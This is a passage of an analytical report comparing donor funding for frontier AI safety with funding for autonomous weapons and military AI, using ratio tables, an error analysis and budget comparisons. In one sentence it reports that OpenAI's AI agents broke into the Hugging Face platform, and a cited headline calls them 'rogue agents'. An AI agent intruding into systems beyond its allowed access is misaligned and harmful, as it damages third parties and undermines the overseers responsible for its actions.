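The Hewlett Foundation has started a $100 million security initiative covering AI and other fast-moving technologies, starting with biotechnology and quantum computing. The Packard Foundation's list also includes a $60,000 fee for two years' membership of the foundation's network for peace donors, the Peace and Security Funders Group. This fee does not fund research.

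The table does not separately count grants that Ford or the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's philanthropic network, make on their own, but this does not mean there are none. The estimate may already include part of any such grants, because the figures for Human Rights Watch and other campaign members start from what they spend, whoever provided the money. Grants to groups outside the campaign would be extra.

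Counting general foundations by their headline totals would distort the estimate for frontier AI safety far more than those for the military areas. Spread evenly over five years, Humanity AI's $500 million is $100 million a year, equal to 19 percent of the best estimate for frontier AI safety in 2025. But hardly any of the coalition's first grants target severe risks from the most capable systems.

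### The ratios at both extremes

Each extreme pairs one area's low count with the other's high count. The last row counts the disputed money in the two military areas only once.

| Frontier AI safety compared with | 2024 lowest | 2024 best | 2024 highest | 2025 lowest | 2025 best | 2025 highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 26 | 91 | 194 | 68 | 181 | 534 |
| Other military AI | 32 | 85 | 1,465 | 55 | 152 | 978 |
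| Both together | 14 | 44 | 171 | 32 | 83 | 306 |

The ratio of 1,465 is close to meaningless because its denominator is a single grant to SIPRI, the amount of which is assumed. The ratio for autonomous weapons and military AI combined is more stable because it does not depend on how grants are divided between the two.

CSET's funding affects the second row more than any other recipient's. At $14.6 million a year, it is more than twice the best estimate for both military areas combined, and it can change the ratio substantially while barely changing the frontier total.

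| Treatment of CSET | Other military AI, 2025 | Ratio, 2024 | Ratio, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by output | $3.5M | 85 | 152 |
| All to other military AI | $15.7M | 16 | 33 |
| All to frontier AI safety | $1.2M | 420 | 462 |
| Left out | $1.2M | 397 | 450 |

Moving CSET from other military AI to frontier AI safety multiplies the 2025 ratio by 14, but raises the ratio of frontier AI safety to autonomous weapons only from 181 to 186. The last row suits a donor who cares only about reducing the dangers of military AI, since much of CSET's military research has a different aim.

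### Which way the errors run

| Source | Main error | Effect if uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's grant list | New grants appear late | Frontier AI safety looks smaller, mostly in the latest year |
| McAleese's survey | Includes government and company money | Frontier AI safety looks larger |
| McAleese's survey | Misses late grants and some funders | Frontier AI safety looks smaller |
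| *AI safety funder bulletin* | Some rows cover other causes or repeat money | Frontier AI safety looks larger |
| *AI safety funder bulletin* | No row for the Future of Life Institute | Frontier AI safety looks smaller |
| Campaign accounts | Leave out members' own work | Autonomous weapons look smaller |
| Future of Life Institute's accounts | Related organisations pass money back and forth | Frontier AI safety looks larger |
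| Future of Life Institute's accounts | No spending by subject | Both military areas look smaller |
| CSET's grant records | Funder files everything under AI risk | Other military AI looks smaller |
| Nuclear funders' grant lists | Descriptions often omit AI | Other military AI looks smaller |
| General foundations' announcements | Headline totals cover all kinds of AI work | Frontier AI safety looks larger |

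Some of these errors offset each other. The bulletin's rows add up to $566 million for 2025, $40 million more than the best estimate. Using the funder's own figure for Coefficient Giving lowers the total by $58 million, and removing overlaps and other causes lowers it by another $8 million, while adding the Future of Life Institute raises it by $26 million. The bulletin's total is therefore only about 8 percent too high, even though it contains much larger errors.

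McAleese's errors offset each other much less. His philanthropic rows for 2024 fall $158 million short of the best estimate, and the $22.9 million his total includes from programmes run by the US government and AI companies offsets only a seventh of that shortfall. One reader of his survey had projected a larger total, $189 million, but expected just $80 million from Open Philanthropy, less than half of what it committed.

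Announced plans can also inflate a total. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. The bulletin's compiler found no sign of the money and left the fund out. Including it would have added more than three times the best estimate for both military areas combined.

Most errors in the military counts make those areas look smaller than they are, but Stop Killer Robots' wider mandate and nuclear funders' headline totals, which cover much more than AI, have the opposite effect. The true amount for autonomous weapons is therefore more likely above $2.9 million than below it. It is harder to say whether the best estimate for other military AI is too high or too low, because it includes $2.3 million for CSET that some donors would not count.

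An error cancels in a ratio only if it changes both totals by the same percentage. Because the autonomous weapons total is so small, better records of philanthropic spending in that area would improve the ratio's accuracy much more than another survey of AI safety funders would.

### What holds under every rule

Frontier AI safety receives far more than the two military areas combined under any reasonable counting rules. It gets 86 percent of the total in 2024 and 94 percent in 2025 even when the calculation uses the low count for frontier AI safety and the high counts for the military areas, and assigns all of CSET's money to other military AI. Undiscovered grants are unlikely to change this. Donors would have to be giving the military areas another $52 million in 2025, about eight times what the best estimate already includes, to bring frontier AI safety's share in that estimate down to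 90 percent.

The military areas also remain small in dollars unless all of CSET's funding is counted toward them. If it isn't all counted, their combined high count for 2025 is $11.7 million, less than half the three-year grant BlueDot Impact received that year.

Which military area gets more money depends on how CSET is counted. If its work is counted by output, other military AI is slightly ahead in 2025, with $3.5 million compared with $2.9 million for autonomous weapons. If CSET is excluded, autonomous weapons receive more than twice as much as other military AI. The exact ratio for autonomous weapons depends mainly on the Future of Life Institute and on how much campaign members spend. Using the high estimates for both instead of the best estimates would cut the 2025 ratio from 181 to 107.

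The ranges for 2024 and 2025 overlap, but the same assumptions affect both, so some of the uncertainty cancels out when the two years are compared. The ratio of frontier AI safety funding to funding for both military areas combined roughly doubles from 2024 to 2025 under each set of assumptions (lowest, best and highest).

### Real changes and changes in the records

Funding for frontier AI safety did grow. Coefficient Giving's figure rose from $168 million to $351 million under the same description of its work, and Longview says its giving more than doubled. The best estimates put the area's 2025 total at 2.1 times the 2024 total, far below the fivefold rise in the published surveys.

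Nearly all of the apparent increase in autonomous weapons funding, from $2.7 million to $2.9 million, comes from the assumption that the Future of Life Institute's weapons work grew as fast as its payroll, so it is not evidence that funding actually rose. Funding for other military AI rose by about $0.55 million, of which $0.45 million comes from two Carnegie grants. Those grants are real new money, but Carnegie's calls for such projects have been years apart, so one round is not enough to establish a trend.

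Changes of label could easily be mistaken for changes in giving. Two examples are Anna Hehir's new title at the Future of Life Institute and the wider mandate of Stop Killer Robots. A count based on these labels would show money moving from one area to the other even though most of the work had stayed the same.

Disclosure is also a problem at the Long-Term Future Fund. According to the bulletin, the fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. Part of the drop is real, since the fund was on its way to closing, but its public database also adds grants late. The database's total for 2026 more than doubled in two weeks, to $0.69 million, as older grants appeared. That was still less than half of the $1.52 million on EA Funds' own payout chart.

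CSET's money from Open Philanthropy was due to last through 2025, so the method used here counts the centre's funding as zero in 2026. That would cut the best estimate for other military AI by two-thirds, even if newer donors paid for CSET to keep all its staff. Researchers comparing the two years could mistake this for a real fall in funding.

We can compare spending over a longer period if we use the campaign's spending to represent all philanthropic spending on autonomous weapons. In 2019 effective altruists spent about 30 times as much on frontier AI safety as the campaign spent in the year to March 2020. Adding a year of CSET's money to the frontier AI safety total raises the ratio to 41. In 2025 the ratio was at least 225, using the low count for frontier AI safety and the high one for the campaign. The 2019 estimate leaves out other donors, but they would have had to give more than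 $240 million that year for the 2019 ratio to match the 2025 one.

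## What the proportions say about priorities

In 2025 donors gave about 83 times as much to frontier AI safety as to autonomous weapons and other military AI combined. It is tempting to conclude that their priorities are wrong and that they should move money towards the military problems. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The military share is small under any fair count.
2. Philanthropy is the right total to look at.
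3. The military problems are comparably serious.
4. People working on those problems could use more money well.

The records support the claim about size. Even under the counting rules most favourable to the military areas, they received only 6 percent of the 2025 total. Frontier AI safety is a wide category that includes laboratories, policy institutes and training courses, while autonomous weapons are a single issue. But even if frontier AI safety were split into ten equal fields, each would still have about 18 times as much money as autonomous weapons. The other three premises are much less certain.

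### Money from governments and companies

Philanthropy is only one source of support for work on a problem. Governments fund some of the research on military AI, including SIPRI's 2025 report on autonomous weapons, and armed forces test their own weapons and write rules for using them. A donor could reasonably think that military safety already has a wealthy funder.

But the rules have large gaps. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) examines the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The directive requires a new review after a "substantial" update to a weapon's AI model, but it does not define "substantial" or set how often the military should recheck a model that keeps learning. British guidance from 2024 proposes outside audits but is not binding.

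A defence ministry is also unlikely to pay people to campaign against its own weapons. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, made a similar point about AI companies to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, saying "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves." Philanthropy is therefore a good measure of the money available for independent criticism and advocacy, but a poor one for technical testing, which governments can fund.

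Companies and governments also fund frontier AI safety. Stephen McAleese estimated that AI companies spent $32 million on their own safety teams in 2024. AI Forge, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has published 15 research challenges for national security. According to Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, the programme will pay for university projects on understanding AI models, controlling them and making them harder to fool. Awards will be about $750,000 to $3 million for one year, so one large award would match all donor funding for work on autonomous weapons in 2025. Counting government and company money would raise the totals for all three areas, but nobody has good enough records to say how the ratio would change.

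### Whether the risks are comparable

Anthony Aguirre wrote *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* in November 2020 because he had the impression that parts of the effective altruism movement doubted the importance of autonomous weapons. He called the issue important, tractable and relatively neglected, and his case for its importance relies heavily on nuclear war. He estimated that a large nuclear war would kill 1 billion to 7 billion people in its first year, and cited estimates of 0.5 to 20 percent for the chance of such a war over the next few decades. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth, the expected additional deaths would number between 500,000 and 150 million. Aguirre thought it very unlikely that replacing soldiers with machines could save as many lives.

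A sceptical reader argued in the comments that wars involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year, so automation that prevented a quarter of those deaths would save roughly 650,000 lives in three decades. The reader accepted that a 10 percent rise in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh this benefit, but thought 10 percent was too pessimistic, partly because a clash that kills fewer soldiers might be less likely to escalate.

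The reader's illustrative figures for nuclear war were 4 billion deaths and a 10 percent chance, or 400 million expected deaths. On those figures, a rise in the chance from 10 percent to about 10.02 percent would cancel the 650,000 lives saved. Aguirre could therefore show that the weapons do net harm with a far smaller increase than his 10 percent, but they would still have to make nuclear war more likely, and neither he nor the reader had data on whether they do.

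*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) explains how autonomous weapons could make war more likely. Major armed forces want to take soldiers out of direct combat. A government that expects fewer deaths on its own side faces less opposition at home to attacking a weaker country. Small clashes between equally strong countries also become easier to start, and some may grow. If automation cut the deaths in each war by a quarter, a one-third increase in the number of wars would cancel the benefit.

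They deliberately assume that the weapons obey the laws of war and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do, which they consider optimistic. They also argue that their subject has received less attention than the risks of superintelligent AI, even though it requires fewer assumptions about future technology. Needing fewer assumptions is a good reason to be more confident that the problem is real, but it is weak evidence of how bad the problem would be compared with losing control of a superintelligent system.

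Aguirre's sceptic doubted that better weapons make governments much more willing to fight, because leaders mostly go to war over national interests. Aguirre cited the American drone programme as evidence that low risk to one's own side encourages the use of force, but conceded that this was evidence about violence rather than war.

The case for treating autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction is weaker. At Aguirre's estimate of about $400 a death, small drones could kill 100,000 people for $40 million. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke examined this scenario in 2022 and found that production limits and cost still made drone swarms uncompetitive with existing ways of killing on that scale. They defined a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions, and thought swarms were unlikely to cause one in the near term. They considered AI in and around nuclear weapons significantly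 more dangerous, and described six ways it could lead to escalation.

If they are right, the most serious military risk is also one of the least funded. The best estimate is that nuclear and peace funders spent $0.65 million on work on military AI in 2025, about 1/800 of the money for frontier AI safety. Including Longview's unpublished grants could raise that figure considerably. Still, a donor worried about catastrophe would learn more from this comparison than from the ratio for autonomous weapons.

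### Whether safety research protects armies too

One defence of the present division is that frontier AI safety research may also make military systems safer. The technical failures that Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) describe are familiar to safety researchers. A targeting model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert. A model's accuracy can decline after deployment without anyone noticing, and its operators may trust it too much. Methods for finding such faults in commercial models could help find them in military ones, which is presumably why DARPA wants universities to work on these methods.

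This benefit depends on armed forces adopting the methods, and donors could pay for safety research for years without any of it reaching a weapons programme. The 2025 paper describes AI researchers as largely isolated from discussions of military rules. It calls for international standards for testing AI weapons, set with researchers' help.

In their 2024 paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that going to war becomes even less politically damaging as autonomous weapons improve. If so, research that makes the weapons more reliable would reduce accidents but make wars easier to start. Donors worried mainly about accidents have some reason to be satisfied with the present division, but those worried mainly about governments starting more wars have very little, since almost none of the frontier AI safety money addresses that.

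Work on weapons might also help with frontier AI. Aguirre argues that a weapons agreement would be good practice because the two problems share features such as arms races, secrecy and rival governments. His critic suggested that civilian AI or supercomputing would be easier to start with. Aguirre answered that there was little political will for agreements on such subjects, and that an agreement would be a useful precedent only if it mattered to armed forces. By the same reasoning, failure on weapons would set back efforts on frontier AI. The precedent so far is discouraging, since Russia and the United States blocked treaty negotiations in November 2026.

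### What the next dollar would do

The argument from neglectedness assumes diminishing returns. The first donors to a problem pay for the best projects, so later donors achieve less with the same money. A simple version assumes that each doubling of a field's funding does the same amount of good. In that case:

value of the next dollar ∝ (seriousness × tractability) ÷ current funding

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Seriousness is the harm the problem could cause, and tractability is the fraction of that harm that doubling the funding would prevent.

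Frontier AI safety had 181 times as much money as autonomous weapons in 2025, by the best estimate. Under this formula, that division suits a donor who thinks frontier AI safety is 181 times as important, where importance is seriousness multiplied by tractability. A donor who thinks it is 20 times as important should give the next dollar to work on autonomous weapons.

Suppose a donor believes that frontier AI has a 5 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people in the next few decades. That amounts to 400 million expected deaths, the same number that the sceptic's figures give for nuclear war. If autonomous weapons raise the chance of nuclear war by a tenth, they add 40 million expected deaths, and frontier AI is ten times as serious. If they raise it by only half a percent, they add 2 million, and frontier AI is 200 times as serious. The present division is then about right, as long as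 both problems are equally tractable. Many donors to AI safety also count the loss of all future generations, which makes extinction far worse than a war with survivors, so they could accept all of Aguirre's numbers and still prefer the present division.

The formula can also fail, because real projects don't lose value smoothly as money arrives. This invented example measures good in arbitrary units.

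| | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Money already given | $3M | $500M |
| Good done so far | 30 units | 2,500 units |
| Average good per $1M | 10 units | 5 units |
| Good from the next $1M | 1 unit | 4 units |

In this example, the weapons campaign has done twice as much good per dollar as the safety field. But it has already briefed every government willing to listen, so another $1 million would mostly pay for more meetings that end in a veto. The safety field has a good research team waiting for funding. The next $1 million therefore does four times as much good in frontier AI safety, even though that field is far larger and has done less good per dollar so far. If one of the governments that had blocked a treaty changed its mind, the next $1 million for the campaign might do 20 units of good instead of one, with no change in either field's share of funding.

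A donor deciding where to give next needs to know what the extra money would buy. For example, restoring Stop Killer Robots' small grants to members to their 2021 level would cost about $193,000 a year, and the campaign already has the staff and members to spend the money. But its Swiss association ended 2025 with a large surplus, so it may not have been short of cash.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues ask for more experts in military policy rather than donations, but donors could pay those experts' salaries. At $120,000 a post, $1 million would employ eight for a year. In 2022, Founders Pledge saw room for more funding but also a shortage of talent, so donors might have to pay for training before they could hire many people.

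### Why donors might still hold back

Governments make the important decisions about weapons, and donors have few ways to influence them. AI companies sometimes let outsiders examine their systems. After its AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee. Armed forces are less open, and charities can't test weapons they aren't allowed to see. Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who runs the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, declined at a conference to describe its programmes because all its systems are classified, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026).

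Legislatures offer another route. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reported in June 2026 that members of Congress had proposed measures both to limit and to expand the Pentagon's use of AI. So at least some of the rules were still being debated, though this is not evidence that a donor's money could change them.

One of Aguirre's reasons for calling the issue tractable is also weaker now. In 2020 he saw little strong corporate interest in autonomous weapons, though his critic warned that defence companies could come to support them. The Pentagon has since asked for more than $50 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, so the companies that make them now have much more to lose from a treaty.

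Some people had also told Aguirre that campaigning against these weapons would antagonise the US government and weaken the campaigners' influence on other subjects. He called this "terribly misguided", because he thinks limits on the weapons would make the United States safer. A funder with many grants in Washington has more reason to worry about losing influence than a group that works only on disarmament, which could explain some donors' caution even if Aguirre is right about American security.

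Funders also tend to support what they know. Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, and its *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* describes an early focus on building institutions and training experts. It now has staff who can judge a proposal in that field quickly. Their time is scarce, and an unfamiliar $200,000 grant may take as much of it as a familiar $10 million one. Its *Request for Proposals*, an open call for AI governance projects, closed in January 2026 partly so that staff could spend more time looking for gaps themselves. Expertise is a sensible reason for one funder to specialise, but it doesn't justify the division across all funders, because a donor with different expertise could fill the gap.

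### Whose judgement the totals record

The proportions mostly reflect the decisions of a few people. Coefficient Giving alone gave about 70 percent of the money for frontier AI safety in 2025, and a small group of anonymous people in Geneva appears to provide most of the campaign's money. If thousands of donors had studied the three areas independently and divided their money this way, the proportions would be some evidence of where money does the most good, because the donors' errors would tend to cancel out.

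The ratio depends heavily on Coefficient Giving. If the funder had moved 1 percent of its $351 million for 2025 to autonomous weapons, that area's total would have more than doubled, from $2.9 million to $6.4 million. The ratio would have fallen from 181 to 82 without any change in the weapons, the risks or the quality of the available projects.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the funder's co-founder Holden Karnofsky announced in 2016 that AI would be a major priority that year. He judged causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, and thought AI did well on all three "for someone in our position". That judgement depends partly on a funder's own staff, contacts and wealth, so another funder could use the same criteria and choose differently.

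When Karnofsky wrote, little money went to frontier AI safety. The Centre for Effective Altruism's survey put spending at $6.56 million for 2016, including some company money. The best estimate for the two military areas together in 2025 is $6.35 million. The two military areas are therefore about as neglected now as frontier AI safety was when its largest funder decided to spend heavily on it. Their importance and tractability need separate arguments.

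Berger still cites neglectedness to explain where the money goes. He told Smith that Coefficient Giving doesn't spend more on American democracy partly because other donors already support it. By that standard, the small military totals are at least a reason for its staff to look at the subject again.

### Money from AI company fortunes

The people who own AI companies could soon give away far more than all current donors combined. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion in May. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and the company has matched employees' donations. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* puts Ransohoff's total for these donors at roughly $370 billion. Giving away 10 percent a year would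 provide $37 billion, which is the basis for Berger's figure of about $40 billion.

The 10 percent is the most doubtful part. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich tells Berger that even wealthy people have tended to give about 1 to 1.5 percent a year. He expects wealth advisers to steer new donors towards donor-advised funds, where money can stay for years. Berger thinks these funds pay out around 20 percent a year on average, though Reich replies that some pay out nothing. But Reich also says that donors who expect AI to create abundance within 10 or 20 years may want to give their money away before then.

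| Share of $370 billion given each year | Total per year | If 5 percent goes to AI safety and military AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $5.6B | $0.28B |
| 5% | $18.5B | $0.93B |
| 10% | $37B | $1.85B |

The 5 percent in the last column is invented, but Berger expects "historically large increases" in giving to AI safety. At the highest payout, the new money would equal the $1.85 billion that the *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts for 2026. Suppose this amount is added to the 2025 totals, and everything not given to autonomous weapons goes to frontier AI safety.

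| Share of the new money for autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons total | Ratio of frontier AI safety to autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.9M | 819 |
| 0.5% | $12.2M | 195 |
| 1% | $21.4M | 110 |
| 5% | $95.4M | 24 |

If the new donors divide their money much as the present ones do, the ratio will hardly change, but the weapons field will have about four times as much to spend as it does now. That increase could matter more to the campaign than any change in its share. If its share rose to 5 percent, the field would have more than 30 times as much as it does now, and it probably could not spend that much well for several years.

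The early signs favour frontier AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation has roughly half of the expected money, and none of the four parts of its AI resilience programme concerns weapons. Anthropic's donors are harder to predict because they are many separate people. Berger said in the Asterisk conversation that the OpenAI Foundation will not defer to Coefficient Giving, and that some of the other donors may listen to Coefficient sometimes and others not at all. Some of Anthropic's donors may fund AI safety because they know more about AI than about arms control, while others may want to limit how armies use the technology that they, as donors, helped to build.

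The money is also volatile. TNW notes that the annual total could approach $100 billion if company valuations doubled and donors gave faster, but that an estimate so sensitive to optimistic assumptions can fall just as far. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its shares rose 17 percent on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Within a week the shares had fallen below their original price, according to Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026). TNW's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* recalls that Sam Bankman-Fried also promised his wealth to effective-altruist causes, then lost it when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed.

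Campaigns on autonomous weapons may be less exposed to such a fall if their donors made their money elsewhere, but no one can check this because the Geneva group is anonymous. If AI fortunes begin to fund work on military AI, donors will also have to consider conflicts of interest. Someone whose wealth depends on a company that sells AI to armed forces might hesitate to fund a campaign against its customers.

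### The Pentagon's request

The Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in the 2027 financial year, up from the $226 million the group received for 2026. According to Breaking Defense, the administration put just $1 billion of the request in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion was in a separate bill that would go through reconciliation, a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority in each chamber.

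Most of the request now looks unlikely to pass. *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (McDougal, 2026) found in August that none of the committees' bills included the reconciliation money. The House Appropriations Committee's summary gives the group $1 billion. In November, Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said that Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). The final amount could still exceed $1 billion, since the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists drone technology among the areas that need steady annual increases.

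The table compares these amounts with the best estimates of what donors gave in 2025.

| Pentagon figure | Amount | Compared with both military areas | Compared with frontier AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full request for 2027 | $54.6B | 8,600 times | 104 times |
| Regular budget request for 2027 | $1B | 157 times | 1.9 times |
| Received for 2026 | $226M | 36 times | 0.4 times |

Donors can't compete with the Pentagon by paying for alternatives to what it builds, so they can only hope to influence how governments spend their money and what rules they follow. The request would increase funding in the campaign's area of work 240-fold in one year, from $226 million to $54.6 billion, while the campaign's own spending has been roughly level since 2019.

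But the Pentagon's request does not measure spending on autonomous weapons. Budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop describe about $54 billion for "autonomous and remotely operated systems", and a drone that a person steers and fires is not an autonomous weapon. Of this, $39.2 billion is for a programme called Drone Dominance, which includes factories and purchases over several years, so comparing it with one year of donations exaggerates the difference. Outsiders also can't work out how much would go to weapons that choose their own targets, because the group is secretive. The Pentagon also funds autonomy and AI outside this group, including through a separate $58.5 billion request for AI and for linking its command systems.

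The comparison also doesn't show how much donors should give. Writing a rule against some use of drones may cost very little, and persuading a government to adopt it doesn't necessarily cost 240 times as much when the drone budget grows 240-fold.

Donations for frontier AI safety would also look tiny next to the spending of the industry they aim to make safer. The industry would have to spend about $4.5 trillion a year to exceed safety donations by the same factor as the full Pentagon request exceeds donations for work on military AI. With only the $1 billion in the regular budget request, the equivalent figure is $83 billion. Actual spending on AI chips and data centres is well above $83 billion and well below $4.5 trillion. By this measure, military AI is more neglected if Congress approves the whole request, and frontier AI safety is more neglected if it approves only the $1 billion.
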